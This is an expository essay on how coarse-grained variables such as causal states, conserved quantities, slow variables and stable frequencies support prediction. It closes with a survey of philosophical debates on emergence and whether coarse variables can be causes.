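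These states are also sets of microstates. An observer who sees x and then y knows that the system is in a microstate that looks like y and came from one that looked like x. For example, if a body moves at a constant but unknown velocity, its present position doesn't determine its next one, but two successive positions do, because they fix the velocity. The observer can either remember the earlier position or build an instrument that measures velocity.

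Causal states can also be coarser than the observer's original partition, as Shalizi and Moore's own examples show, although they summarise their proposal as a refinement of that partition. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals look the same from either end. If an observer records their average direction as an arrow, reversing the arrow never changes a forecast, so both arrows belong to the same causal state. If someone reads the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, at fixed temperature, the readings are as unrelated as coin tosses and there is only one causal state.

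#### Systems with long memories

Materials whose behaviour depends on their past are a natural test of the argument. The magnetisation of iron in a magnetic field also depends on the fields applied to it earlier. Physicists can handle this by treating the magnetisation as a second variable alongside the field, so they no longer need to know the earlier fields.

Glass is harder to summarize. Ordinary window glass is brittle under a sudden blow but effectively liquid under a stress that lasts long enough. In spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, the response to an oscillating field changes with the field's frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude. Some changes inside these materials take geological time, so a measurement today may depend on events long before the experiment.

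Shalizi and Moore reply that such a material can get temporarily stuck in an enormous number of arrangements, separated by energy barriers of different heights. Their coarse variables are the probabilities that it is in each arrangement. These probabilities change slowly as the material crosses the barriers, and their present values are enough to forecast the change.

This reply preserves the principle that some set of present variables can replace the history. But it requires what physicists call "a macroscopic number of macroscopic degrees of freedom", so the summary is no longer small. Shalizi and Moore acknowledge that instruments may not be able to measure the additional variables. The choice of time-scale also matters, because they treat barriers as infinitely high if the material is unlikely to cross them during the experiment. The theory therefore identifies the best possible summary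 of a glass, but an agent may not be able to use it.

#### Emergence as predictive efficiency

Different observables lead to different causal states, and Shalizi and Moore compare them by *predictive efficiency*, the predictive information divided by the statistical complexity. This is the fraction of the stored information that helps predict the future, and it is 0.27 for the golden mean process. They say that one set of variables *emerges* from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and has a higher predictive efficiency.

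Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, whose internal energy fluctuates slightly. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond, 4.4 bits of new uncertainty arise, which leaves 28.9 bits of predictive information and an efficiency of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and half of that is useless for prediction after a nanosecond, so the efficiency is 0.5. The contrast would be greater over equal times, because the efficiency for the energy would be almost 1 at a nanosecond and the efficiency for the microstate would be almost zero at a millisecond.

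The ratio doesn't measure how much the agent learns from a variable. Whether a sealed flask contains an even or an odd number of molecules never changes, so that variable has a predictive efficiency of 1. It would count as emergent in this sense, yet almost nobody has a use for it. The theory also doesn't explain why a few variables, such as temperature, are useful for so many kinds of matter. Shalizi and Moore say that, as far as they know, nobody has the answer.

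### Does the microstate improve the forecast?

An observer's causal states are the best summary of the coarse record, but someone who could also see the microstates might forecast better. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studies when that extra information helps. It starts with a microscopic process X and a coarse process Z computed from X, and defines two machines for predicting Z. The ε-machine groups together histories of Z that give the same forecast of Z's future. The υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying") groups together histories of X that give the same forecast of Z's future. The υ-machine forecasts at least as well as the ε-machine, because the history of X determines the history of Z.

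Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure. Z has *informational closure* if X's history gives no more information about Z's future than Z's own history does. It has *causal closure* if its two machines have equivalent states, and *computational closure* if merging X's causal states can produce Z's causal states. The go/stop light has informational closure because its own history is enough to forecast it.

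Informational and causal closure always occur together. If the history of Z is as informative as the history of X, then the states of the ε-machine form a lossless grouping of the histories of X. The υ-machine is the coarsest such grouping, so its states can be formed by merging those of the ε-machine. But the ε-machine is already the coarsest lossless grouping of the histories of Z, so merging any of its states would lose information, and the two sets of states must match. Causal closure is therefore a claim about prediction. Rosas and colleagues caution that it supports conclusions about interventions only if X includes everything relevant.

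Either of these properties implies computational closure as long as Z depends only on the present microstate. The implication can fail if Z encodes, say, the previous microstate, because the present microstate may not determine the previous one.

Computational closure alone guarantees much less. In one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, the microstate in effect records both the latest toss of a fair coin and the next one, but an observer of the coarse process sees only the latest. The coarse process looks like ordinary coin tossing, with a single causal state. Merging all the causal states of any process produces a single state, so the coarse process is computationally closed. Its observer still has 1 bit of uncertainty about every next toss, though anyone who can see the microstate knows the result for certain.

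In terms of lumpability, informational closure requires a grouping of X's causal states that stays Markov from every starting distribution, while computational closure requires this for at least one. The starting distribution matters for the coin, whose second toss is no longer random if its microstate starts as "heads now, tails next". The exact theorem adds technical conditions.

Many coarse variables have none of these properties. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with three states, a, b and c, in which a and b have the same probabilities for what comes next. For illustration, let the chain move from either of them to a, b and c with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and from c to a with probability ¼, staying in c otherwise. Someone who sees the full state needs only two causal states, {a,b} and {c}. Someone who sees only "a" or "not a" has to track how many steps have passed since the last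 a. The longer the run of "not a", the more likely the chain is to be in c, so the probability that a comes next falls from 0.375 after one "not a" to 0.3 after two and 0.268 after three, and continues towards 0.25. Each run length is a separate causal state, so the predictive model of the coarse process needs infinitely many states, while the model of the microscopic process needs two.

#### A gas in two chambers

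The Ehrenfest model, one of Rosas and colleagues' case studies, represents a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. The microstate records which chamber each molecule is in, and the coarse variable is z, the number of molecules in the left chamber. At each step, z falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are on the left, so z has all three kinds of closure. With 40 molecules, an agent can forecast z optimally by distinguishing 41 values instead of about 10¹² microstates.

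The same example shows that closure and predictive efficiency are different standards. If there are 40 molecules and the selected molecule always moves, the microstate has an entropy of 40 bits and each step adds log₂ 40 = 5.3 bits of uncertainty, so its predictive efficiency is 0.87. The number of molecules on the left has an entropy of only 3.7 bits, but each step adds 0.98 bits, so its efficiency is 0.74. By Shalizi and Moore's definition, this coarse variable does not emerge, even though an agent forecasting it gains nothing from knowing where each molecule is.

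In another case study, Rosas and colleagues conclude that the energy of an Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, is causally closed. Their argument assumes that exchanging any two spins leaves the energy unchanged. This is true if every spin interacts equally with every other, but not in the familiar version where spins on a grid interact only with their neighbours, so the result is less general than it looks.

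McKenzie's review *Emergence* (2025), which ranges from physics to sociology, likewise treats a level of description as well defined if it has closure. But closure is hard to establish from data. Shalizi and Moore point to algorithms that find the right causal states given enough observations and mild statistical assumptions, but Crutchfield and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a practical time. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle to applying their theory to large real systems is estimating large ε-machines.

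### Trading accuracy for brevity

Causal states preserve all the predictive information in a record, however little some of it is worth. An agent with limited memory may prefer a shorter summary that forecasts slightly less well. The *information bottleneck*, a development of Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, expresses this trade-off. Let X be what the agent has observed, Y what it wants to know, and T its summary of X. The agent chooses the probabilities with which each value of X leads to each value of T so as to minimise

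I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the information the summary T stores about X, and the second rewards information about Y. The number β is the most memory, in bits, that the agent will use to gain one bit about Y. If β is 1 or less, the best summary is blank, because T can never contain more information about Y than about X.

For the golden mean process, remembering the last symbol takes 0.918 bits of memory and gives 0.252 bits about the future, so it is better than remembering nothing only if β exceeds 0.918/0.252, or about 3.65. A partial memory that depends on chance becomes worthwhile at a lower β. Suppose the agent notes the last symbol only when it is a 0, and then only occasionally, at random. Each note stores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits about the past and gives log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits about the future, so making these notes is worthwhile once β exceeds about 2.7. *Optimal Causal Inference*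 (2007) applies this kind of compression to the same process and finds that a second state appears as the model is allowed more complexity.

As β grows without limit, the agent keeps all the information that helps predict Y and nothing else. Crutchfield and colleagues explain that if Y is the whole future of the observations, the result is the causal states. They add that Y can also be a coarse-graining of the future, and then the agent also discards details that affect only what it doesn't want to forecast.

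The agent has to choose Y, because the objective only compares summaries for a given Y. Setting Y equal to X to avoid the choice doesn't help. The objective becomes (1 − β) I(X;T), so the best summary is blank if β is below 1 and complete if β is above 1, and no value of β favours a particular abstraction. If Y is the future of the observations, the agent still has to choose what to observe, a choice that Shalizi and Moore leave to the observer. An agent can take Y from its task, and researchers who apply the bottleneck to colour words must likewise decide what a word should convey.

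The best summary of a system depends on which Y it has to predict. For example, if two fair coins are flipped independently and hidden, the best one-bit summary records the first coin's face when Y is that face, and whether the faces match when Y is whether they match. Each summary predicts its own Y perfectly, but the mutual information between the two summaries is zero, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

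## What chaos leaves predictable

The best summary of a system depends on what the agent wants to predict, but few details of the system help predict anything far away or much later. Almost nothing about the molecules in a sealed flask has a traceable effect on next week's thermometer reading, or on anything in the next room. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on formalising abstraction, argues that chaos induces abstractions because it destroys most of the usable information about a system before that information travels far. On his account, an abstraction is a summary of the information that remains.

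### Conserved quantities

Wentworth's argument has four premises:

1. Some uncertainty about a system is unavoidable, because measurements are imperfect and the surroundings add noise.
2. The dynamics amplify most of this uncertainty until it covers the whole range of possible states.
3. The dynamics do not amplify uncertainty about a few quantities, such as energy.
4. Only those few quantities help an agent forecast the distant future from large-scale measurements.

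He concludes that a short list of numbers can replace the full description of the system.

On a billiard table with no friction and perfectly elastic balls, collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total. A player who knows the total to within 1% still knows it to within 1% after a million collisions, although they lost track of the balls after about eight. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. In a gas, the corresponding quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. They determine the temperature and pressure, so an observer can calculate both without knowing where any molecule is. For example, if the atoms in a litre of helium have 152 joules of kinetic energy, the pressure is 2E/3V, or about 101,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure.

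The loss of information has a precise form. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues for defining chaos as *mixing*, which means that any bundle of starting states eventually spreads through all the available states like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Let A be a set of starting states that a measurement could pick out, and B any set of later states. In a mixing system,

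P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t increases.

If chaos is defined as mixing, a sufficiently old measurement of a chaotic system makes practically no difference to the probability of any event. This definition doesn't quite match the one based on exponential error growth, because errors in some mixing systems grow more slowly than exponentially on average.

Billiard balls and colliding molecules can mix only among states with the same total energy, so a measurement of their total energy at the start still holds later. But the baker's map mixes over its entire range of states, so no coarse measurement of the start helps with a distant forecast. Chaos therefore doesn't guarantee the third premise. Energy is conserved because of the laws of mechanics, which apply to orderly systems as well as chaotic ones.

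Wentworth claims that most dynamical systems conserve some quantities, and that chaos makes everything else unpredictable. The baker's map conserves nothing useful, but other systems conserve a great deal. If the planets didn't attract one another, each would keep the size, shape and tilt of its orbit forever. In some systems Werndl describes, regions of stable motion lie beside regions of apparently random motion, so how much detail an agent can forecast depends on where the system starts.

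### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message along a line, and it usually arrives garbled. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) uses the game as a model of information travelling through any long series of noisy steps, in space as well as in time. In this model, M₀ is the original message, Mₙ is the version after n steps, and each version depends only on the one before.

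Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases. It also cannot fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit, each further step loses almost no information. In the long run, the only information that remains is what later steps preserve almost perfectly.

Suppose the message is one bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each player passes on the wrong value 1% of the time. After n players the bit is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.98ⁿ. Its mutual information with the original is 0.92 bits after one player, 0.56 after ten and 0.013 after a hundred. If the message is a word, and the players often mishear individual letters but never how many there are, the last player still gets the right length, however many players there are.

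The theorem also describes what perfect preservation requires. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for the probabilities that Mₙ gives to the possible original messages. If a step loses nothing, the versions before and after it must give the same probabilities, so

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

Wentworth calls this a *deterministic constraint*. Word length is an example because it is exactly the same in each version. The function fₙ groups messages that support the same conclusions about the original, much as a causal state groups histories that support the same forecast.

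A constraint may hold exactly only in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece and throws the first away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on, with an independent random error of typical size σ in every cut. No single string in one generation exactly matches any string in the next. Yet the average length settles down, because there are more and more errors to average over. After n generations, its typical error as a measure of the original length is

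σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ. If σ is 1 mm, the average is therefore typically within about a millimetre of the original length after any number of generations. If the person had made only one copy each time, the typical error would be 10 mm after a hundred generations.

A reader commenting under *The Telephone Theorem* called the mathematics "pretty tautological". In this reader's summary, an agent needs to keep only the probabilities that a message gives for the original, and those probabilities eventually stop changing. The reader also knew of no general way to find a system's conserved quantities. The criticism is fair, because the theorem's assumptions are too weak to single out temperature or any other familiar variable.

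The theorem rules out nothing for an isolated gas that obeys Newton's laws, because those laws are deterministic and reversible, which makes the whole microstate a deterministic constraint. Wentworth gets the usual variables by assuming that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty, which adds noise between successive snapshots of the gas. But the theorem doesn't require chaos, since any noise that destroys information is enough.

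In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth describes trying to find the quantities that survive chaos by approximating the dynamics as linear within small regions. This failed because a chaotic trajectory leaves any small region and later returns close to where it started, so what chaos destroys depends on the whole loop. He still expects searching for constraints to be easier than calculating long-range probabilities directly, which requires summing over all the possible noise.

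What a distant observer can learn also depends on the path the information takes. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, describes a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Someone far away along one beam can receive the programme, someone along the other can receive the heart rates, and people in most other directions receive neither.

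### Is the surviving summary small?

A solid water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (6 × 10²³), but six numbers specify its position and orientation. Wentworth uses this example in the AXRP interview and adds a few more numbers for the lid. The bottle shows that small summaries exist, but the argument about chaos doesn't guarantee them. Wentworth points out that a summary would be no help if it needed a mole of variables minus ten million, and he regards the actual number as an empirical question. He later conceded that he had assumed, from intuitions about physics, that deterministic constraints would be few, and that this is arguably false in general.

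Even the bottle retains much more information than the six numbers describe. Its scratches last for years, and in cold glass most atoms keep the same neighbours for far longer. The six numbers are enough for carrying the bottle, but telling it apart from another of the same make requires more detail.

Copying can preserve detail that would otherwise disappear. Take the bit with a 1% chance of error per step, but keep three copies and correct any copy that disagrees with the other two after each step. The corrected value is now wrong only if at least two copies fail together, which has a probability of

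3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

After a hundred steps, the bit is right with probability 0.97, compared with 0.57 for a single copy, and about 0.8 bits of information survive instead of 0.013.

Genes persist in a similar way, because cells copy DNA accurately and repair much of the damage to it. A child inherits roughly six billion letters of DNA, about 70 of which are new single-letter changes. Along one line of descent, a given letter has about a 1 in 80,000 chance of changing in a thousand generations. People preserve written records by copying them and comparing the copies. Owners protect property by locking doors and putting objects back when somebody moves them, so an ornament may be in the same place after ten years even though many small disturbances could have moved it.

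One possible answer to such cases is that an abstraction can summarise a whole system or a small part of it, such as a genome. This is consistent with the Telephone Theorem, since information preserved by repeated copying reaches distant times. But it weakens the claim that the summary is small, because a complete summary of a library's text can't be much shorter than the compressed text. To know which details will last, an agent has to know what gets copied, repaired or guarded, which it can't learn from the general behaviour of chaotic systems. The argument also doesn't cover words such as "accurate", which describe how a statement relates to the world.

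### Slow variables

Most useful coarse variables don't last forever. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to the machine, but it has no detectable effect in another galaxy. The Telephone Theorem concerns the limit of an infinitely long chain, where information about the gear's speed is lost. Over finite times, an agent can also rely on variables that change slowly.

Herbert Simon and Albert Ando's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961) explains how such variables arise. It studies *nearly decomposable* systems, whose parts are strongly connected internally but only weakly connected to one another. Each part quickly settles into an internal balance. After that, the parts affect one another mainly through their overall states, so the agent can ignore the details within each part.

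A building with several rooms is the usual example. Air mixes easily within a room, whereas heat leaks slowly through the walls. Suppose that a temperature difference within a room shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, every 10 minutes, and a difference between rooms shrinks by the same factor every 10 hours. After an hour, the fractions that remain are

within a room: e^(−60/10) = e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.25%

between rooms: e^(−1/10) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%.

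By the time a 4 °C difference between two corners of a room has shrunk to 0.01 °C, a 4 °C difference between two rooms has shrunk only to 3.6 °C. An agent forecasting the building's temperature an hour ahead therefore needs about one number per room.

The number of variables an agent needs depends on how far ahead it is predicting. After one minute, 90% of the temperature difference within a room remains, so a forecast for the next minute needs the temperature in different parts of each room. After three days, less than 0.1% of the temperature difference between rooms remains, so a single temperature describes the building.

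Room averages are approximately closed. The heat flowing through a wall depends on the temperature of the air beside it, which differs slightly from the room's average. The difference stays small because mixing within the room removes it much faster than heat flow through the wall creates it. Simon and Ando proved their theorem for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, so it doesn't automatically apply to turbulent air. The separation between fast and slow changes still helps in choosing which variables to try.

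### Stable frequencies

A casino can forecast the share of reds on a fair wheel over a year, even though it can't forecast the next colour and no conserved or slow variable would help it do so. The *method of arbitrary functions*, which Henri Poincaré applied to such a wheel in the 1890s, explains why the share is predictable.

An idealized roulette wheel turns at a steady speed for a fixed time and then stops. As the starting speed increases, the result alternates between red and black in bands of speed, each of width h. The player's speed varies from spin to spin according to a probability density spread over a range L. The density can have almost any shape, as long as its slope is never steeper than M.

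Compare a red band with the black band next to it. Each speed in the red band has a counterpart in the black band at a distance h, and the density differs between the two by at most Mh. Across the whole width h, the two bands' probabilities therefore differ by at most Mh². There are L/2h such pairs in the range, so

|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ (L/2h) × Mh² = MhL/2.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the distance of either from one half is half the difference between them:

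|P(red) − ½| ≤ MhL/4.

With M = 0.04, h = 0.01 and L = 10, the bound is 0.04 × 0.01 × 10/4 = 0.001, so the probability of red is between 0.499 and 0.501. A density that rises linearly from zero to 0.2 at the middle of the range, then falls linearly back to zero, has this maximum slope. In 10,000 independent spins, the number of reds will usually be within about 100 of 5,000.

For any density of this triangular shape, M is 4/L² and the bound simplifies to h/L. The result is therefore reliable only if the player's speeds cover many bands. If a player is skilled enough to keep every spin within two neighbouring bands, h/L is ½ and the bound allows any probability of red.

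Spinning the wheel for twice as long halves the width of the bands, which makes each result harder to predict and brings the probability of red closer to one half. An error in the wheel's speed produces an error in position that grows only in proportion to time, so the wheel isn't chaotic. In a chaotic system the bands narrow much faster. In Bernoulli's shift, if we call the result red when the number is below ½ after n steps, the starting numbers that give red and black alternate in bands of width 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Each step therefore halves the bound on how far the probability of red can be from one half. With a triangular starting density over the interval from 0 to 1, the probability is within 0.0005 of one half after ten steps.

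The philosopher Michael Strevens calls processes of this kind *microconstant*. The range of starting conditions divides into many small regions, and the same proportion of each region leads to a given outcome. On the wheel, that proportion is one half for red. It would be two thirds if the red bands were twice as wide as the black ones. Strevens's *Bigger than Chaos* (2003) applies the idea to animal populations. Small details of a rabbit's path may determine whether it meets a fox, but the share of rabbits that foxes catch in a month can depend on little more than the numbers of rabbits and foxes. An ecologist can then forecast the population without following individual rabbits.

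The calculation assumes a smooth density of speeds to derive a stable probability of red, so one objection is that it presupposes probabilities for the speeds. It does need the assumption. If someone always started the wheel at a speed that gives red, the slope condition would fail and so would the conclusion. Strevens replies that smoothness can be a fact about frequencies. The speeds that people actually produce in long series of spins are smoothly distributed, and so would be the speeds in nearly all the series that could easily have occurred instead. The explanation then starts from how hands and wheels behave, not from probabilities.

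Strevens also argues that small disturbances tend to smooth out irregular starting conditions, and this can be shown for the wheel. Suppose an independent disturbance, whose density has slope at most M, is added to each intended speed. The density of the final speed is then an average of shifted copies of the disturbance's density, so its slope is also at most M, however irregular the intended speeds were. This weakens the smoothness assumption but doesn't remove it, because the disturbance's density still has to be smooth.

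Mixing also requires an assumption about the starting density. Werndl notes that the forecast from any starting density eventually becomes practically useless, provided the density doesn't concentrate probability on a set of states with zero volume, such as a single exact state. This condition allows much rougher densities than a bound on the slope does, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how long an agent must wait.

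Forecasts of energy use information from the starting state that the dynamics preserve, whereas forecasts of the share of reds hardly depend on the starting speeds. Measuring those speeds more precisely would barely improve the forecast of reds unless the measurements could resolve individual bands.

### Large-scale order is not a sign of chaos

In *Explaining Chaos* (1998), the philosopher Peter Smith writes that one novelty of chaotic systems is that they combine large-scale order with small-scale disorder. His example is the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of a fluid heated from below. From a wide range of starting states, the solutions approach a limited set of states, called an *attractor*, and then stay near it. One can therefore predict the general pattern of the motion, but small errors in the starting state spoil predictions of the path near the attractor.

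Werndl finds that not all chaotic systems have this combination, and that some non-chaotic systems do. The baker's map and chaotic billiards preserve volume, so a bundle of states can change shape but not total volume. The bundle therefore can't shrink onto an attractor, which makes these systems chaotic but not predictable in Smith's sense.

One example of a non-chaotic system is motion in a plane that contains a disc. States inside the disc travel in circles around its centre, and states outside approach that circular motion. An agent can predict that the system will end up circling in or near the disc. But if lap time depends on the size of the circle, two nearby starting points on different circles gradually drift out of step, so a small error in the starting point eventually ruins a forecast of the exact position.

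Werndl's finding concerns predictability through attractors, but she knows of no other combination of large-scale predictability and small-scale unpredictability that is characteristic of chaos. An agent therefore can't infer from a predictable coarse variable that the underlying motion is chaotic. It also can't assume that a chaotic system has a useful coarse variable.

### Weather and climate

Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be usefully forecast about 10 days ahead. They calculated that measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would add up to five days. If the gain is the full five days, the formula for the prediction horizon implies that errors double about every day and a half.

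Under the formula, each further tenfold improvement would add five days, without limit. Zhang and colleagues instead found evidence of a limit that would remain even if the model and the measurements of the starting state were nearly perfect. Errors at small scales, such as those of individual thunderstorms, grow faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to them, so each refinement in measurement adds less time than the one before. The usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks.

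A more recent paper, *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), gives reason to doubt the two-week limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting states of a machine-learning model so that its forecasts matched the weather that followed, and the forecasts then retained some skill for more than 30 days. This hasn't extended practical forecasts of daily weather to a month, because the method requires knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for faults in the model, as they helped a different model much less.

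Forecasters can look further ahead when a slow variable affects the weather. The upper ocean stores a lot of heat and changes temperature much more slowly than the air. Forecasters can therefore often predict El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, several months ahead. They can often also predict how it will change the chances of drought or heavy rain in many regions, though not which days will be wet.

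Climate is the long-term pattern of weather, including its averages and variability, and meteorologists usually calculate it over 30 years. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London at noon on a particular day next July. But July averages about 19 °C there and January about 6 °C, so anyone can confidently forecast that next July will be much warmer than next January. That forecast depends on the Earth's tilt and position in its orbit, and knowing today's weather improves it by almost nothing.

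In the notation of mixing, a weather forecast estimates P(B | A), the probability of later weather B given the present weather A. A climate forecast estimates P(B), the distribution that remains once A no longer helps predict B. That distribution changes with the season, sunlight and the concentration of greenhouse gases, and the climate forecaster has to work out how.

Physicists can estimate how much greenhouse gases warm the planet without predicting any particular storm. Wentworth's argument about conserved quantities doesn't explain this by itself, because the atmosphere gains and loses energy. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates nearly the same amount into space. If greenhouse gases reduce the outgoing radiation, the planet warms until the two flows balance again.

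Climate forecasts also have large uncertainties. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Better measurements of today's weather would do little to narrow that range, which comes largely from uncertainty about how clouds and other parts of the climate system respond to warming. The starting state does matter for forecasts of regional climate over the next decade, because they also depend on slow, irregular changes in the oceans.

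## What emergence means, and whether coarse variables are causes

Forecasters say El Niño causes droughts, although one could in principle trace every drought's history molecule by molecule. Scientists who defend this language often call large-scale phenomena *emergent*. The word covers several claims, one of which is incompatible with something a useful coarse variable provides. Calling a variable emergent also doesn't settle whether it causes anything.

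### Behaviour that nobody could deduce

The philosopher C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own or in other combinations. Philosophers now call this *strong emergence*. Broad's examples included chemical compounds. He thought no amount of knowledge about silver and chlorine would reveal the properties of silver chloride to someone who had never come across it. Within a few years, physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain how atoms bond, and chemistry no longer seemed a promising source of examples. David Chalmers, a more recent defender of the idea, thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence.

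Strong emergence would matter a great deal to forecasters. Suppose gases obeyed an extra law that applied only to collections of more than a million molecules. Someone who knew the exact microstate and the laws for small groups of molecules, and who had unlimited computing power, would still mispredict how a flask of gas behaves. Nobody has found such a law for gases.

Some physicists use "strongly emergent" differently. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* calls behaviour strongly emergent if no algorithm can answer a certain question about every system of a given type, whatever its size. But in the paper's account, the microscopic rules still fix each answer, so this behaviour is not strongly emergent in the philosophers' sense.

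### Novelty that is compatible with reduction

Many physicists use "emergence" to mean only that a whole has properties its parts lack. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. McKenzie defines emergence as this kind of novelty, and adds that nobody has established whether a novel property must also be unpredictable or irreducible.

The physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972) is the usual reference for this view. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. In one of his examples, the nitrogen atom in a pyramid-shaped ammonia molecule passes back and forth through the plane of the hydrogens tens of billions of times a second, so an isolated molecule doesn't settle into either orientation. A sugar molecule is much larger and, in practice, never turns into its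 mirror image. Chemists therefore need the concept of handedness to describe sugar, even though the relevant laws treat both forms alike.

Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, argued in *Less Is Different* (2011) that novelty and reduction can occur together. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with the behaviour of the parts or of smaller systems, and he calls a theory reduced if one can deduce it from another theory using suitable definitions. One of his examples is the method of arbitrary functions, applied to a roulette wheel. As the bands of starting speed that lead to red or black shrink to zero width, the probability of red approaches one half for every smooth distribution of speeds, which is not true of a wheel with wide bands. This behaviour is novel, but we can still deduce it by calculating the limit. Real wheels come close to the limit even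 though their bands have some width, so the result applies to them too.

### Outcomes that only simulation can reveal

Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines another sense of emergence. A large-scale outcome is *weakly emergent* if someone who knows the microscopic rule and the starting state can derive it, but only by simulation.

The standard examples come from Conway's Game of Life, where a cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is alive. A five-cell pattern called the R-pentomino takes 1,103 steps to settle into stationary, blinking and steadily moving pieces. People found that number by running the pattern, and no known formula would have given it.

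A useful coarse variable provides the shortcut that Bedau's definition rules out. Under rule 146, a run of black blocks loses one block from each end at every coarse step, so a run of 101 black blocks will disappear after 51 coarse steps. Anyone can work this out by subtraction, so the run's disappearance is not weakly emergent. The irregular pattern in the other cells may well be, because nobody knows a shortcut for it. The temperature of a sealed flask an hour from now is also not emergent in Bedau's sense, since a forecaster can calculate it without simulating any molecules, even though people often cite temperature as a model case of emergence.

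Some variables fall between the two cases. For example, the 63-colour version of rule 110 is closed, but a forecaster still has to run its rule step by step.

### The argument against coarse causes

A forecaster can use a coarse variable without believing that it causes anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument*, which he set out in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and later refined, is the best-known reason to think that coarse variables don't. Kim was writing about the mind. Suppose someone feels thirsty and reaches for a glass of water. The argument has five premises:

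1. *Distinctness.* The thirst is not identical to the brain state that underlies it.
2. *Dependence.* A person's thirst cannot differ without some difference in their brain state or another physical state.
3. *Completeness.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. *Exclusion.* If an event has one sufficient cause, nothing distinct from it is also a cause of that event, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two assassins' bullets hit at the same moment.
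5. *No double causes.* Ordinary actions are not like the assassination.

The third premise implies that the hand's movement has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state. The thirst is distinct from the brain state, and this is not a case of double causes, so the fourth premise implies that the thirst doesn't cause the movement.

The second premise blocks an escape. One might say that thirst causes only other mental states, such as the intention to drink. But the intention depends on a brain state of its own, so the thirst could bring it about only by bringing about that brain state, which is a physical event and already has a physical cause. (Philosophers usually call the third premise "causal closure". It is a claim about physics as a whole, whereas the closure of a coarse variable concerns one variable and how well it can be forecast.)

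Kim concluded that thirst must either be identical to something physical or cause nothing. Critics replied that the argument proves too much, because nothing in it is specific to minds. If we replace thirst with the temperature of a gas, and the brain state with the gas's microstate, the same argument implies that temperature causes nothing either. Ned Block asked whether causal powers would "drain away" if physics had no smallest scale. Kim answered that a whole can have effects that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table does when it breaks a scale. That answer allows tables to be causes, but temperature needs a different defence, because a coarse variable and a microstate both describe the whole system. For a simple gas, Kim could reject the first premise and say that temperature is identical to the average energy of the molecules' motion.

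Jessica Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) starts from the appearance that many large-scale things depend on their parts yet have effects of their own. She recognises two ways to preserve this appearance. One is to reject completeness and say that the whole has a new causal power, which amounts to strong emergence. The other is to say that the coarse property has some of the microstate's causal powers and no others. The two causes then don't compete, because the same power produces the effect. Wilson calls this Weak emergence, a use of the term that has nothing to do with simulation. *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation* disputes her claim that these are the only two strategies and suggests questioning how the problem was set up.

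### Proportional causes

Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) describes a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. It is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would also have pecked at a crimson one. It wouldn't have pecked if the triangle hadn't been red. Yablo calls red the *proportional* cause, because it includes everything that made a difference to the pecking and leaves out the rest.

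The reply rejects the fourth premise, exclusion. Yablo suggests that a brain state is related to a mental state as scarlet is to red. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not competing causes like the assassins' bullets. Similarly, Hoel (2025) points out in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that many arrangements of the molecules in a room would have made a thermostat read 20 °C, so the particular arrangement was not necessary for the reading, but the room's temperature was.

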